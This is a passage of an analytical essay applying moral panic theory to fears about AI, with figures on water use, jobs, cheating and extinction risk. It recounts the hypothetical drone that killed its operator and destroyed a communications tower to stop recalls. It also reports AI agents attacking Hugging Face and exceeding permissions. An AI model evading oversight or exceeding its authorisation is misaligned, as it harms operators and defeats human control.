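Goode and Ben-Yehuda avoid part of this problem by looking at what people say about a threat. If the signs of excess are invented figures, exaggerated figures and neglected greater harms, an analyst can check claims against counts, which is much easier than judging whether fear is proportionate to harm.

In an example Cohen invents, records show about 200 bogus asylum seekers a year. A newspaper that says such people are flooding the country has exaggerated, whatever its readers think about asylum. Goode and Ben-Yehuda note that a roughly true claim can also exaggerate details such as the number of victims, the cost, how widespread the harm is, and how inevitably a small harm leads to a larger one. They accept that methamphetamine is a harmful drug, but doubt the many news reports that trying it produced "instant addiction".

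Their preface borrows a good example of a neglected greater harm from the sociologist Barry Glassner. Road rage attracted more public concern in the United States than drunk driving, although it killed only a couple of dozen motorists a year and alcohol was responsible for roughly 16,000 road deaths. We can see that this ranking is wrong without deciding how frightened a motorist should be of road rage.

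But if people rank two dangers wrongly, that doesn't show which concern is out of proportion. People may have worried too much about road rage, or they may have worried about it the right amount and far too little about drunk drivers. The same problem applies to a critic who tells people to worry about air pollution instead of AI. The critic also can't answer those who fear extinction by counting the many deaths air pollution has already caused, because they are talking about deaths that have not happened.

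### Hall's mugging figures

In *Policing the Crisis*, Hall and his colleagues used crime figures to contest the claim that muggers had suddenly appeared on British streets. Mugging was not a legal category, so they used figures for the nearest one, assault with intent to rob. According to Sociology Twynham's *Stuart Hall Policing the Crisis* (2014), a guide for school students, this crime rose by an average of 33.4% a year from 1955 to 1965 and by 14% a year from 1965 to 1972. Since the crime was growing more slowly than before, Hall argued that its growth could not explain the panic.

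P. J. Waddington replied in a 1986 article, which an anthology later reprinted as *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1995). He accused Hall of confusing rates of change with increments of change. If the 1955 figure is set at 100 and grows at those average rates, it reaches about 1,785 in 1965 and 4,466 in 1972. It rises by about 168 a year up to 1965 and about 383 a year after that. So the annual percentage increase more than halved while the number of extra assaults each year more than doubled. Compounding averages is only approximate, and recorded crime depends on what victims report. Even so, the official figures supported anyone who thought in 1972 that street robbery was getting worse faster than ever.

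Anyone who follows lists of AI incidents can make the same mistake. If a list grows from 100 entries to 150 in one year and to 210 in the next, its growth rate falls from 50% to 40%, but it gains 60 entries in the second year, compared with 50 in the first. A headline saying that AI incidents were slowing down would be misleading.

Waddington also complained that Hall contrasted moral panic with "sober, realistic appraisal" but gave no criterion for telling them apart. He used racial attacks as an example. They may bring rising reports, angry editorials and demands for tougher policing, much as mugging did. To call the reaction to mugging a panic and the reaction to racial attacks overdue, a sociologist must have stated a rule before knowing which cases it would cover.

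### LSD and the charge of contradiction

Cornwell and Linders (2002) took the criticism further in a study of the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s. They concluded that disproportion was so hard to define and measure that the concept of moral panic was "virtually useless". According to Goode, they also argued that the reaction to LSD was proportional to the threat.

Goode replied to his critics in 2008 that if threat and concern cannot be compared, nobody can call concern about LSD either excessive or proportionate. This is a fair objection to the claim that the fear matched the danger, but it is weaker against someone who claims only that people reasoned sensibly from what they had read. In March 1967 *Science* published a paper that claimed LSD damaged human chromosomes. The paper was wrong, but a parent who heard about it that spring had good reason to be afraid.

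Goode is convincing about particular claims. He calls the chromosome paper shoddy and says any responsible reporter could have learned this by telephoning an expert. A careful refutation appeared in 1971 and got far less attention. News reports claimed that six young men on LSD had stared at the sun until they went blind, which was false. In 1966 the chair of New Jersey's drug study commission called LSD the greatest threat facing the country and more dangerous than the Vietnam War, in which more than 6,000 Americans died that year.

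His comparison with alcohol is less convincing. He points out that alcohol harms unborn children and can make drinkers hallucinate or believe they are invincible, yet it caused no comparable outrage in the sixties. He also criticises journalists for not asking what proportion of LSD users went mad or jumped off buildings, but his own article doesn't give that figure. Without it, a reader can't tell whether LSD was more or less dangerous per user than alcohol. The case shows that some of the fear was based on falsehoods, but it doesn't show how excessive the fear was.

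Claims about LSD were easier to test than claims about extinction because many people had taken the drug by 1971 and researchers could examine them. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic*, a chapter that defends the concept against its critics, argues that researchers can test for exaggeration empirically if they study actual conditions as well as how people define them. This approach suits the LSD dispute, but extinction has not happened, so researchers cannot study it in the same way.

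### Facts, values and the choice of cases

Garland's distinction between factual and moral complaints applies to proportion too. He thinks sociologists can measure fairly reliably how often people do something, how much damage they cause and even how large a risk is. He disagrees here with sceptics such as Simon Watney, who argued that the sociologist is only comparing other people's picture of the world with his own. But Garland accepts that people will disagree on moral questions and that no measurement will resolve their disagreement.

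Two lecturers might agree, for example, that one student in ten used a chatbot to write an essay, but disagree about whether this is a petty offence or a betrayal of what a university is for. Counting more essays would not settle their disagreement. The fear of losing control of AI also has a moral part. Someone who believes that no company has the right to gamble with everybody's lives may object as strongly to a 1% chance of disaster as to a 10% chance. A critic who proved that the chance was 1% would not have answered that objection.

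Researchers' own views of a danger also affect which reactions they are willing to call panics. Garland thinks the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 seemed to meet all five of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic, yet Best, Jenkins and Goode all refused to call it one in interviews about six months later. Garland suggests this was partly because nobody knew how likely further attacks were. He thinks the main reason was ethical, because they did not want to act as debunkers when so many people were grieving. Within about six years, other writers were calling the response a moral panic. The response itself had not changed, so the difference lay in how later observers judged the danger and felt about the dead.

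David and colleagues notice something similar in the 2008 banking crisis and climate change, which some researchers may leave out of moral panic studies because they consider the concern proportionate, or even too weak. If researchers study only the alarms they already think excessive, nobody learns anything new from the finding that moral panics are excessive.

### How the label assumes its own conclusion

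When the harm lies in the future, a critic can easily argue in a circle:

1. To call concern about losing control of AI a moral panic is to say that the concern exceeds the harm.
2. Nobody can know that it exceeds the harm without an estimate of the harm.
3. No record of past catastrophes can supply the estimate, so it has to be a judgement about the future, and the concern is excessive only if that judgement is low enough.
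4. A person who uses the label has therefore already assumed that the risk is low.
5. That person can't then offer the label as a reason to believe that the risk is low.

The *Los Angeles Times* columnist who wrote about data centres says that a moral panic emerges when large numbers of people "freak out about something that doesn't warrant the freak-out". By that definition, a reader has to know how much concern AI warrants before she can tell whether concern about it is a moral panic.

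A critic can avoid this circularity by giving separate reasons for a low estimate of the risk, for instance that current methods will stop improving before AI systems become dangerous, or that companies will always be able to shut the systems down. These may be good arguments, but calling the concern a "moral panic" doesn't make them any stronger, so anyone who wants to answer the critic should address the arguments and ignore the phrase.

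People who are alarmed about AI can make the same circular argument in reverse. If they say that concern cannot be a panic because the danger is real and enormous, they have assumed a high estimate of the danger. Both sides can assume less about harms that people can already count, such as water use or false accusations of cheating, because they can take their estimates from meter readings or university records.

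### One sum, opposite verdicts

Whether spending on AI risk is excessive depends heavily on the estimated probability of catastrophe, as a calculation with invented values shows. Suppose governments spend $100 billion on a response that removes a tenth of the risk of AI killing everyone. If each life is valued at $1 million, the lives of the world's roughly 8 billion people are worth $8,000 trillion. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the response, the expected benefit is a tenth of *p* times $8,000 trillion, or *p* times $800 trillion. This equals the cost when *p* is 0.0125%, or 1 in 8,000.

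| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Result after spending $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $8 billion | Loss of $92 billion |
| 1 in 8,000 | $100 billion | Break-even |
| 1 in 100 | $8 trillion | Gain of $7.9 trillion |

Observers can agree about the cost, the value of a life and the effect of the response and still reach opposite verdicts, with those who believe the first estimate calling the spending a panic and those who believe the last calling it a bargain. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, which is low by experts' standards, is about thirty times the break-even point.

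This doesn't show that the alarm is warranted, because stakes this large can be used to justify almost any reaction. At a chance of 1 in 100, the same calculation would justify spending up to $8 trillion on the response, more than the American federal government spends in a year. It would equally justify any rival scheme whose promoters said it would remove a tenth of the risk.

That tenth is the weakest number in the calculation. If the response removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, it would break even at a probability of 12.5%, and many people seriously worried about AI would reject it. If it increased the risk, perhaps by handing the lead to a less careful developer, it would not be justified at any probability. Campaigners who rely on the size of the stakes therefore have to show that their proposal would work.

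Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something worth far more the next day. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger raises the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Most people conclude that the calculation goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where. A chance of 1 in 8,000 is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. But someone who can't defend any particular estimate, and points only to the number of lives at stake, is making an argument similar to the mugger's.

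### Waiting to see what happens

It might seem that time will show whether concern about AI is excessive. Goode and Ben-Yehuda cite two scares that look excessive in hindsight. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic, and a quarter of the population had received a vaccine by the time the government abandoned the programme as unnecessary. The year 2000 computer bug, which had worried many experts, caused only minor, scattered problems.

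Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, so the small number of failures may mean that the danger was small or that the repairs worked. Separating these explanations requires a comparison with places that made fewer repairs, which provides some evidence, though it is disputed. Critics of the spending point to countries such as Italy, which prepared late and also had few failures. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that foreign suppliers had already made.

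Doctors found the swine flu virus at an army base months before vaccination began, and it hardly spread beyond the base, so the vaccine cannot explain why the pandemic never came. The danger was smaller than officials feared, but they could not have known that in the spring of 1976, when they had to decide whether to order the vaccine. A response can therefore be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary.

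If the world reaches 2040 without an AI catastrophe, people will probably repeat the argument about the Y2K bug on a larger scale, with some saying the danger was imaginary and others that precautions prevented it. Comparing countries couldn't settle the argument, because human extinction would affect all of them. Smaller failures are more useful to study. Researchers could compare how often AI agents exceed their permissions at companies with and without a particular safeguard, and learn something about both the danger and the precaution while there is still time to act on the results.

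### Are the symptoms of panic evidence?

Goode lists several signs of disproportion that an analyst can look for without first estimating the danger. The press repeats atrocity stories that turn out to be untrue. People use words such as "plague", "scourge" and "unprecedented", and present unusually bad outcomes as typical. Reporters and legislators don't check whether the alleged harms are happening. Politicians propose laws that suspend constitutional guarantees, and activists attach their own causes to the campaign.

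These clues might offer another way out of the circle. If they accompany false alarms more often than real threats, finding them in the debate about AI would be a reason to think the danger is small. That reason is weaker the more often they accompany real threats too.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 alarms concern real threats. An observer who knows nothing else about a particular alarm should give it a 10% chance of being justified. Suppose also that 60% of the real alarms and 80% of the false ones have panic-like features. Then 60 real alarms and 720 false ones have these features. Seeing them should therefore lower the observer's estimate only slightly, from 10% to 7.7% (60 out of 780). An observer who started at 50% would end at about 43%.

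The features would matter much more if real threats seldom had them. If 20% of real threats had them instead of 60%, the observer's belief would fall from 10% to 2.7%. These percentages are invented, and sociologists would struggle to replace them with real ones because they have mostly studied alarms that they already considered excessive. They know a good deal about how people talk during false alarms but much less about justified ones.

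AIDS suggests that signs of moral panic are not especially rare when a threat is real. In the 1980s people wrongly feared catching the disease from toilet seats and handshakes, and many treated gay men as folk devils. AIDS has since killed more than 40 million people. Goode lists "epidemic" as hyperbole, but it was the correct medical term for the spread of AIDS.

The other criteria do not help either. A post on Points, a blog about the history of drugs and alcohol, argues that rising concern, consensus and volatility describe the process but do not distinguish a moral panic from other responses. The post reserves the term for responses that are "empirically and demonstrably wrong" about their subject. Applying that test requires facts about the subject, which are available for some concerns about AI.

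### Bottles of water

A popular claim holds that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water for every question. It seems to come from research led by Shaolei Ren at the University of California, Riverside. In 2023 his team estimated that GPT-3, an early model, used half a litre for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers, including the water that power stations used. A half-litre bottle for every answer would be 10 to 50 times that estimate. The claim does have some basis, because in 2024 Ren and the *Washington Post* calculated that the larger GPT-4 used about one bottle to write a 100-word email.

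Later figures from companies are far lower. Google said in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. Google has an interest in reporting a low figure, and it left out the water used to generate the electricity, which might add about a millilitre. Even with that water included, an estimate of half a litre would be hundreds of times too high for such a request.

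Writers who check their sources can also make mistakes. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compared the water needs of a planned Google data centre in Chile with those of the local population. A confusion of units made the data centre's relative water use appear about a thousand times too high. The blogger Andy Masley spotted the error, and Hao corrected it.

Some of the alarm also looks excessive by the test of neglected greater harms. Researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres of every kind used about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity used another 211 billion. American golf courses used more than 500 billion gallons in 2020. Data centres have multiplied since 2023, but people who worry about the nation's water without considering uses such as golf probably have the wrong idea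 of where it goes.

However, a national total is a poor guide to water use in a particular town. In 2021, Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water. A resident could dismiss every story about bottles of water and still have a strong reason to ask where the water for the next data centre would come from.

The *Los Angeles Times* columnist says that data centres use a lot of water, "though not nearly as much as some claim". He is right that some claims are too high, but he gives no figures for how much water data centres use or how much anyone claims they use. If heated language is a sign of disproportion, then his use of the term "freak-out" is also a sign of it.

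### Half of all jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They estimated which occupations machines could technically take over, not how many jobs employers would cut. Many articles and speeches left out that distinction and said robots would take nearly half of all jobs.

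In 2016, three economists working for the OECD re-examined the question by looking at the tasks individual workers do, because two people with the same job title may spend their days differently. They estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. By 2023, American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013, so those who had repeated the 47% as a forecast of mass unemployment within ten years were wrong.

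Their mistake is a good reason to distrust the next round percentage in a headline, but a poor reason to expect AI to have no effect on jobs. Frey and Osborne and the economists who arrived at 9% all wrote long before chatbots could draft a contract or write a computer program, so the lower figure is no better a guide than the higher one to what current systems will do. A worker who wants to know about her own prospects would learn more from recent hiring in her occupation.

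### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. He said the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its human operator because the operator kept calling off strikes. When its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders. News outlets around the world repeated the story, just after the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction.

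Hamilton then explained that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. Nobody had run the simulation. The episode fits two of Goode's clues very well, because the story described an atrocity that had not happened and many journalists published it before checking with the Air Force.

An exaggerated or invented claim of this kind reveals a fault in the debate but not the size of the risk, because a false story can rest on sound reasoning. Hamilton himself said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. The fact-check that discredited the drone story in 2023 was correct, but a reader who concluded from it that AI systems do not go beyond what their developers authorise would have been wrong. Three years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although they killed nobody.

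## Whether a moral panic can be warranted

The story that a drone killed its operator was false, but people who heard it and worried about AI systems exceeding their instructions were worrying about a real problem. Moral panic theory has no settled name for this kind of alarm. Goode and Ben-Yehuda define a moral panic as excessive, so by their definition it cannot be warranted. Cohen, who gave the term its standard meaning, came to think that some moral panics were good and that there were too few of these.

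### Cohen's good panics

Cohen spent much of his later career on political violence. In 1991 he co-wrote a report for the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem on the interrogation of Palestinian detainees. In *States of Denial* (2001), he examined how governments and ordinary people avoid facing atrocities and suffering they know about, and distinguished three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people say nothing happened. In interpretive denial, they admit that something happened but call it something else, as when Israeli officials spoke of "moderate physical pressure" instead of torture. In implicatory denial, they accept what happened but say it was justified or not really bad.

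Cohen connected denial with moral panics in *Moral panics as cultural politics* (2002), the introduction to the third edition of *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. He complained that the media fall easily into panics about familiar targets but will not sustain one about torture or massacres in distant places, and that a footballer's ankle injury gets more coverage than a political massacre. He described his own politics as "encouraging" something like moral panics about such things. He suggested that campaigners might deliberately recreate the conditions that had made the Mods and Rockers panic so successful, including exaggeration. In an interview, Vice's *Mods, Rockers, Folk Devils, Deviants*, he gave the example of an incest case that people had covered up for two decades, and said it had needed "a good moral panic".

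The 2002 introduction does not mention climate change, but Cohen returned to moral panics in a journal issue in 2011. David and colleagues, in their introduction to that issue, report that he counted climate change, pollution, corporate crime and crimes by states among the legitimate concerns he would call good panics. Panchev (2013), in *‘Good Moral Panics’ and the Late Modern Condition*, explains that Cohen saw some panics as "anti-denial" movements, which bring into public view what others have hidden or tolerated. Denial and moral panic can also occur together. Brisman and South (2015), in *New “Folk Devils,” Denials and Climate Change*, use Cohen's terms to argue that organised opponents of climate science have tried to turn climate scientists into folk devils.

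A "good" panic might just be one whose leaders share the sociologist's politics. According to Panchev, Cohen thought that the leaders of moral campaigns had become closer in class, education and ideology to the sociologists who study them, so the two groups more often saw a problem in the same way. In *Whose side were we on?*, Cohen (2011) acknowledges that the panics sociologists study are invariably the bad ones. But a campaigner against immigration may also believe that society is in denial, so the sociologist's approval cannot be the test of whether a panic is warranted. For torture, a better test is evidence that it took place.

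Cohen's inclusion of exaggeration is more troubling. Suppose that soldiers kill 10,000 villagers and newspaper readers abroad hardly notice. A campaigner who says that 20,000 died is exaggerating, but readers may still care far less than 10,000 deaths deserve. This is probably the strongest case for a good panic, but acting on it is dangerous, because a government that can disprove the exaggerated figure will find it easier to cast doubt on the true one.

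### Three ways to remove the contradiction

One solution is to drop disproportionality from the definition and define a moral panic by its form, as a sudden public alarm with a stereotyped wrongdoer (the "folk devil"), a sensational case and demands for action. Cohen's original wording allows this, and Rohloff, who wanted to include climate change, dropped the folk devil as well. Cohen never fully decided whether a panic had to be disproportionate. When Vice's interviewer asked whether disproportion defined a panic, he agreed that the theory assumed it, then said that a panic did not have to be exaggerated, and called the matter "a sticky point".

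Defining a moral panic by its form lets researchers study an alarm before anyone knows whether it is justified. David and colleagues think it could also widen the field beyond the reactions that sociologists want to debunk. But readers will still understand "panic" in its ordinary sense, so someone who hears that the campaign against torture is a moral panic will conclude that there isn't much torture.

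Another solution is to keep disproportionality and find a different word for justified alarm. Critcher would call a good moral panic an oxymoron, according to David and colleagues. Garland also thinks "panic" gets in the way of what Cohen meant, and he suggests "passionate outrage", a phrase from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. He points out that sociologists have terms for overreaction and underreaction but none for a morally appropriate reaction, yet anyone who calls a reaction excessive must have some idea of what an appropriate one would be.

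However, an analyst who has two terms to choose from must judge the danger before naming the reaction. Garland mentions a dispute among criminologists about the Dutch response to an Islamist extremist's murder of the film director Theo van Gogh in Amsterdam in 2004. Some considered whether the response was a moral panic. Another proposed "cultural trauma", a term for the permanent effect of terrible events on a group's memory and identity. In Garland's view, they were partly arguing about how grave the murder was and how much respect the response deserved. Two observers could agree about everything Dutch newspapers and politicians did and still choose different terms.

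The remaining solution is to judge the problem and the reaction separately, because people can respond to a real danger in the wrong way. In February 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed two-year-old James Bulger near Liverpool. The crime was horrific without any exaggeration. But the trial judge remarked that violent films might be part of the explanation, and journalists seized on the horror video *Child's Play 3*, which one boy's father had supposedly rented. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos. Cohen reports that police checked the families' homes and rental lists and found no sign that anyone had watched that film or a similar one.

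Cohen's own introduction supports this approach. He says that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it never happened, and he distinguishes a reaction that is too large from one aimed at the wrong target. But separate judgements do not produce the single verdict people usually want from the label. They also require a theory of causes, since burning videos would have been less foolish if such films did turn children into killers. Nearly every response to a serious problem includes something foolish, so one foolish act does not make the whole reaction a panic.

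### Satanic cults and ordinary abuse

Child abuse tests all three solutions, because people have imagined it, exaggerated it, responded to it sensibly and ignored it. From about 1983, children and adults in therapy told stories of secret satanic cults that tortured, sacrificed and ate children. Cohen notes that both conservative Christians and feminist psychotherapists promoted these stories, and calls the episode one of the purest cases of moral panic. The anthropologist Jean La Fontaine examined 84 alleged cases for the British government and reported in 1994 that she found no evidence of satanic abuse. Garland considers the British panic entirely delusional but its effects real, since some people were still in prison because of it when he wrote in 2008.

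He contrasts this with the neglect, violence and sexual abuse that children suffer in more ordinary circumstances. Those harms are real, and he thinks that once they became visible, people would have condemned them and tried to control them even without hysterical reporting. An early panic may even have helped by forcing politicians to pay attention.

People can still respond badly to real abuse. In July 2000, after the murder of eight-year-old Sarah Payne, the *News of the World* began printing the names, photographs and addresses of convicted sex offenders, 79 of them within about two weeks. On a housing estate near Portsmouth, crowds of up to 300 marched on the homes of alleged paedophiles every night for a week. Some of the people the newspaper named had done terrible things, but the campaign risked driving offenders whom the authorities were already monitoring into hiding.

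The satanic scare counts as a moral panic whether the term is defined by form alone or by excess. The newspaper's campaign also qualifies by form, but whether it was excessive depends on how far parents overestimated the danger from strangers. Judging the threat and the response separately is more informative. The cults did not exist, so no response to them could have protected a child. The campaign addressed a real crime, sexual abuse, and the problem was its method.

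Over the same years, children were being seriously abused in British children's homes. Those who complained to senior staff, officials and politicians met disbelief and cover-ups, which Cohen describes as "a chilling denial". British society was therefore overreacting to imaginary abuse by satanists while underreacting to real abuse by care workers. Whether concern about child abuse was excessive depended on the kind of abuse.

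Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, and he began his research for *Beyond Tolerance* (2001) expecting to show the same about child pornography on the internet, which he thought was rare. He found instead that the danger had been neglected, because there was a great deal of this material and much of it was worse than most people could imagine.

Garland uses the case to show how an analyst's moral judgement can affect the analysis, because Jenkins describes himself as a libertarian who found that this went beyond even his tolerance. But Jenkins had also been wrong about a fact, and he would have stayed wrong if he had relied on his experience of earlier false alarms instead of looking at the evidence.

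### The ethics of attribution

Garland points out that the label "moral panic" nearly always comes from an outside sceptic and carries some aggression even in scholarly writing. He calls it "the analyst's revenge on the forces of social reaction", and finds very few cases of sociologists applying it to a concern they appear to share. He also describes an "ethics of attribution" that restrains its use. The label may fit an episode and still seem too tactless to use, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

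Grief often makes a campaign hard to criticize. When 18-year-old Leah Betts died in November 1995 after taking ecstasy, her parents went on television to warn others and quickly became authorities on drugs. Cohen observes that disagreeing with them would have seemed insensitive. A critic of the proposed ban on AI companions for minors faces the same difficulty with Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI over her son's death. Few people would, or should, tell her that she was taking part in a moral panic. Someone who judges the problem and the response separately can take her case seriously and still argue that the ban is too broad.

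The conservative Hammer and the investor Andreessen both dismiss fear of AI as a moral panic. Their use of the label does not fit one of the views of its politics that Cohen discussed. On that view, left-wing and liberal writers had adopted the label so thoroughly that nobody could expect conservatives to use it against liberal causes.

Garland's observation is much better supported. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist applies the term to opposition to data centres, while Luccioni and LaCroix apply their version of it to warnings of extinction and treat the harms of data centres as real. Both have reasons for applying it where they do. But from the label alone, a reader learns mainly that the person using it does not share the worry.

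### Greco and Brown's definition

In *The Last Moral Panic* (2025), Greco and Brown try to define the term so that it expresses more than an unwillingness to accept other people's views. In their definition, a moral panic is "collective, corrective-intended behaviour" based on an irrational belief that exaggerates the threat from a social problem. Because the definition still requires disproportionality, a moral panic cannot be warranted under it. The definition also requires collective action, so someone who tells a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity but does not join others in acting on that belief is not part of a panic, even if she is mistaken.

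Greco and Brown's definition separates irrational beliefs from exaggerated ones. A parent who believed the mistaken 1967 paper about LSD and chromosomes had an exaggerated but reasonable fear. If she had joined a campaign against the drug for that reason, she would not have been panicking by their definition. This is fairer to people misled by apparently good evidence, but it means a large and harmful overreaction might not count as a panic if most of those involved had trusted a bad source in good faith.

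Greco and Brown end by discussing how advances in AI may limit the use of the concept of moral panic. Their definition requires showing that a belief is irrational, which becomes harder as AI improves. A father who sees a convincing fake video of an attack outside his daughter's school, and joins other parents in demanding armed guards, has a false belief but has not reasoned badly.

Fear of AI itself poses a similar problem. Most people cannot examine the newest systems, so they have to decide whom to trust. A person who trusts Hinton and a person who trusts LeCun may both be reasoning sensibly, although they cannot both be right about the danger. An analyst who calls people irrational for trusting Hinton would have to show that they ignored something they could have checked.

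### Concern about AI under each definition

The choice of definition changes the verdict on some concerns about AI much more than on others.

| Concern | Panic defined by form | Panic defined by excess | Problem and reaction judged separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes under Rohloff's definition, but doubtful if a panic needs an agreed folk devil | Depends on an estimate of a future danger | The danger is in dispute, but firebombing an executive's house is a bad response to any danger |
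| Job losses | Doubtful, because the worry has lasted for years and has no single culprit | Yes for forecasts that robots would soon take half of all jobs, undecided for current systems | Some illustrators report losing work, and limits like those the Writers Guild won address that kind of loss directly |
| Cheating with chatbots | Yes | Probably yes at first, since surveys in 2023 found no jump in cheating | Some students cheat, but treating a detector's result as proof punishes innocent ones |
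| AI companions | Mostly yes | Undecided, because nobody knows how often they harm teenagers | Some cases are grave, but a total ban would also stop harmless use |
| Data centres | Mostly no, since a dispute about water needs no deviant | Yes for a bottle of water per question, no for the worry in The Dalles | Neighbours bear real costs, but throwing acid at a building does not reduce them |

Worry about cheating counts as a moral panic, at least in its early months, whether the term is defined by form or by excess. Fear of losing control of AI is the concern whose classification depends most on the definition. A critic can call it a moral panic by adopting Rohloff's wording, and a campaigner can deny that it is one by requiring a folk devil that everybody recognises, without either of them addressing how dangerous AI is.

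Judging the size of the danger separately from the merits of a response is more useful for deciding what to do. A legislator who doubts that AI will ever escape human control might still support placing outside evaluators in AI companies, because they cost little and would catch smaller failures. Another who is terrified of extinction might oppose a pause in one country because she expects less careful developers elsewhere to take the lead. Either would be mistaken to settle the matter by asking whether the public is panicking.

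### Reacting too little

Moral panic theory has no criterion for underreaction. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five features identify concern that exceeds the harm, but they do not distinguish a society that ignores a serious danger from one that is rightly calm. Cohen came to see this as a defect. He told Vice that the theory was not very significant if it covered only overreaction, and he wrote in 2002 that sociologists should expose apathy and denial as well as hysteria.

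In April 1993, two months after James Bulger's death, white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a black 18-year-old, at a London bus stop. An official inquiry reported in 1999 that institutional racism had contributed to the police's failure to bring his killers to justice. Cohen thought the case never quite became a moral panic because the police were too powerful to serve as folk devils, the wider public did not identify with young black men from the inner city, and there was no consensus that the problem extended beyond the police. By the same reasoning, a society is most likely to neglect a harm when a powerful institution inflicts it on people with whom the majority does not identify.

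A Dutch scandal fits that description and involved an automated system. In 2013 the media reported that Bulgarian migrants were fraudulently claiming benefits in the Netherlands, and angry politicians demanded stricter checks. The tax authority's software scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud and treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for money, many of them from immigrant families, and dismissed their complaints for years. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Fraud by a few people had caused an immediate outcry, but the much larger injustice to parents took years to become a national scandal.

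People may also underreact to a potentially fast-growing danger because they count only the harm it has already done. At the start of February 2020, the *Washington Post* told Americans in a headline that flu was a much bigger threat than the new coronavirus, "for now". That was accurate at the time, but Covid killed more than 300,000 Americans before the end of the year.

Cohen's three kinds of denial could help researchers recognise underreaction, but people can use them as carelessly as they use the word "panic". Trump's description of extinction risk as a "hoax" has the form of literal denial. Luccioni and LaCroix's argument that the attack on Hugging Face was a company's security failure, not a story about rogue agents, has the form of interpretive denial. Either claim could still be correct, since some alleged dangers are hoaxes and some events have duller explanations than the popular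 ones. A charge of denial therefore needs evidence about the danger, just as a charge of panic does.
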